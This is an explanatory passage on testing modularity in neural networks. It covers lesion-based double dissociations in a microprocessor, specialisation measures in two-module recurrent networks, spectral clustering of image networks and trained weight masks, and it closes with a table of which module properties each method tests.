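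Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. Some of these were necessary only for Donkey Kong and others only for Space Invaders, which meets the strict definition of a double dissociation. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip had separate machinery for each game.

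Separate deficits don't prove separate modules. In the microprocessor Jonas and Kording studied, each transistor contributes to a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and all the games run on the same circuits. A transistor can still be necessary for only one game, because the games issue different instructions as they start. Jonas and Kording add that the pattern is unlikely to carry over to other games. A fourth game might need both the "Donkey Kong" and the "Space Invaders" transistors.

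The chip does have modules, including a unit for arithmetic and a set of registers that store numbers. The lesions didn't reveal them because each game uses many modules at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as the same calculation. Tasks given to language models can also combine several operations. A question about what someone believes may require memory, grammar and logic, so a deficit on that question alone doesn't show which has failed. Testing lesions on many tasks from the same domain, as Han and colleagues did, partly guards against this problem, because lesioning a group of neurons that matters only for one task's combination of operations should have little effect on the other tasks.

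The comparison with neural networks is limited because engineers designed the chip to run any program, whereas training could give a network units that are useful for only one game. The experiment shows that game-specific failures can occur without game-specific parts, but it does not show how often this happens in trained networks.

### Two modules that need not specialise

Béna and Goodman started with networks built from two structural modules and tested whether the modules took on different functions. Each module had 25 densely connected neurons, and they varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. The networks were recurrent, so the neurons updated their activations over several time steps and could exchange signals at each one.

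Each module received a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The modules could divide the work almost completely. Each could recognise its own digit and send the other module only one bit of information, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

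- In the probing measure, they trained a new classifier to identify each digit from one module's activations. A specialised module should reveal its own digit and not the other.
- In the ablation measure, they trained a new readout to identify the digits from both modules together, then disabled one module. The loss should affect mainly that module's digit.
- In the correlation measure, they kept one digit the same while the other changed, and checked how similar a module's activations stayed. A specialised module's activations should stay similar when its own digit is unchanged.

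They rescaled each result so that 0 meant no link between a module and a digit, and 1 meant a perfect link. A module's preference, *F*, is its score for digit 0 minus its score for digit 1, and

specialisation = |F₀ − F₁| / 2,

where F₀ and F₁ are the preferences of the two modules. Suppose a classifier can identify a module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. After rescaling, these scores are 0.9 and 0.5. If the other module is the mirror image, the preferences are 0.4 and −0.4, and specialisation is 0.4.

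All three measures gave similar results. Specialisation was weak even when the structural modularity, Q = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*), was above 0.4, which researchers generally consider very modular. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5.

The formula helps to explain this. With 25 neurons in each module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction. If *p* is 0.1, Q is 0.41, but the modules still have about 62 connections each way for a task that needs only one bit. With a single connection each way, Q is 0.498. Networks whose modules can exchange very different amounts of information can therefore have similar values of Q.

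Specialisation also depended on the inputs. When the two digits were often the same, the modules specialised less, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. They specialised more when each received letters from a different part of the alphabet, because learning to recognise one module's letters was then less useful for recognising the other's. This suggests networks are more likely to separate two tasks when the tasks involve different material, as faces and furniture do.

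The modules also specialised more when they had few neurons or few connections between them. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections mattered more, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered more, and the modules specialised once each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that language models specialise without an energy budget, because a model can have plenty of energy and still have too few neurons for everything it could learn from its training text.

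Specialisation also depended on how the modules produced an answer. They specialised more when they shared one readout, or when their signals had to pass through a narrow layer of five neurons. When each module had its own readout and the more confident readout gave the answer, one module often determined most of the answers. That module needed information about both digits, so it scored low on specialisation. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that deciding and supplying information are different functions, so this division is arguably a kind of specialisation that their measures miss.

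The modules' specialisation also changed from one time step to the next. With steady pictures and many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy pictures, which provided new information at every step, it kept falling. In another experiment, the digits appeared at random times. While only one digit was visible, both modules came to represent it. Once both digits were visible, each module first specialised in its own digit and then gradually became less specialised. A lesion or recording at a single moment could therefore be misleading about what a module does over time.

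These networks are very small, and the researchers decided in advance where the modules were. They note that they could have missed specialised groups of neurons that cut across the two modules. Their measures show what a newly trained classifier or readout could learn from the activations, not how the original network used them. The experiment is still strong evidence that separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions, because the task was so well suited to dividing the work.

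### Searching for modules in the wiring

Most trained networks don't have two obvious halves, so a researcher who wants to study modules has to find them first. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for them without choosing any category beforehand. They treated an image network as a graph whose nodes were neurons or feature maps. They measured the strength of each link either by the absolute size of the weight between two units or by how closely the units' activations rose and fell together. They then used spectral clustering, which divides a graph so that strong links fall mostly within groups.

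They divided each cluster by layer, disabled the resulting groups and compared the damage with that from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. An unusually large number of clusters were important for overall accuracy. But the average cluster wasn't always more important than a random group. In a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, disabling clusters did roughly 1.1 to 1.5 times as much damage as disabling random groups, depending on the clustering method. In an 18-layer network also trained on ImageNet, disabling clusters did slightly less damage than disabling random groups.

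The clusters rarely corresponded to classes. In every network that Hod and colleagues lesioned, removing a cluster affected classes more evenly, on average, than removing a random group of units. Yet in most of the networks, a single generated image could activate a whole cluster more strongly than a random group, which suggests units in a cluster respond to related visual features. A cluster that detects fur or straight edges would fit both results, since many classes depend on such features. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify what a cluster does or how clusters interact, and they recommend using it to choose which groups to study more closely.

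### Learning which weights a task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules made of weights instead of units. They argue that a unit can do little more than pass signals along. Two tasks can share such a unit but use different weights for their computations. Disabling the unit would then harm both tasks and hide the fact that they use separate weights.

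Their method is to train a mask for each task. They freeze the trained network and multiply every weight by a 1, which keeps it, or a 0, which removes it. Each weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept. Training then adjusts these chances to reduce

total loss = error on the chosen task + *α* × Σ *l*,

where *l* is a number for each weight that increases with its chance of being kept, and *α* sets how strongly the method favours removing weights. The weights that remain at the end can perform the task without the rest. Reversing the mask removes exactly those weights, which shows whether the network can still do other tasks.

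Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers, which is evidence of some specialisation.

The next experiment produced a more surprising result. A network received two pairs of numbers through separate inputs and had to add each pair. Since both jobs were the same, it could have used one set of weights for both. In a recurrent network, the accuracies were:

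| Weights removed | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for pair 1 | 2% | 100% |
| Those needed for pair 2 | 99% | 2% |

This is an almost perfect double dissociation between two identical operations. The network had learned addition twice, once for each pair of numbers. The low scores were partly guaranteed, because the network cannot add a pair of numbers without the weights that carry them in. But the high scores on the other pair show that the network hardly needed those weights to add that pair. Separate deficits can therefore reveal parts that really are separate without giving any reason to think that the parts do different kinds of work.

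Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks duplicate functions because sharing them is hard to learn. To use one adder for both pairs of numbers, a network would have to bring each pair to it in the same format and send each answer to the right place, using ordinary weights that must move and transform the signals at the same time. They found the same lack of sharing in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. The network could have undone each shuffle in its first layer and reused the later layers, but it mostly used new weights for each task until it began to run out of unused ones.

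Masks can also isolate the weights that a single class needs. Csordás and colleagues took convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained one mask on all ten classes and others with one class left out. Leaving out a class removed the weights that only that class needed, and accuracy on it fell sharply while accuracy on the other classes fell little. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. These findings are compatible with the results of Hod and colleagues, because the weights that one class needs may be scattered over many clusters.

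Because a mask is trained, it may select weights that do a task in a way the intact network doesn't. It also removes any weight that isn't needed for the examples it was trained on. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, then trained masks on examples that included "jump" alone but left out longer commands containing it. The masked networks failed on those longer commands. The researchers concluded that the intact network had learned separate weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule. But the pressure to remove weights may also have damaged a general rule that the intact network used. The reversed masks are better evidence on this point, because their training didn't reward preserving or harming the other task.

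### Which properties of a module the methods test

A researcher can use these methods to test some of the four properties of a module that Béna and Goodman list, but no method covers them all:

| Method | Sub-function | Domain specificity | Separate modifiability | Encapsulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite lesions, as in Plaut's network | No | No | Yes | No |
| Medler and colleagues' lesions and recordings | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
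| Béna and Goodman's three measures | Partly | Yes | Partly, through a new readout | Indirectly |
| Hod and colleagues' clusters | No | Partly, from generated images | Partly, by comparing classes | No |
| Csordás and colleagues' masks | Yes, for a task chosen in advance | No | Yes | No |

Masks give the most direct evidence about sub-functions, because the remaining weights must perform the task without the others. But the researcher still has to define the task. Finding a mask that preserves addition doesn't show what steps the remaining weights use to add, and a mask for "social reasoning" could include weights for reading the question.

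Encapsulation is the property researchers have tested least. Béna and Goodman's probing measure comes closest to testing it, although they present it as a test of sub-function. When each module receives only its own digit, any information it has about the other digit must have come from the other module, so the measure shows how much information has passed between them. This doesn't work in an ordinary image network, where the face units and the object units receive signals from the same picture. If a classifier can identify a chair from the face units, the information may have come straight from earlier layers rather than from the object units. Only intervening directly on the object units would show whether it came from them.
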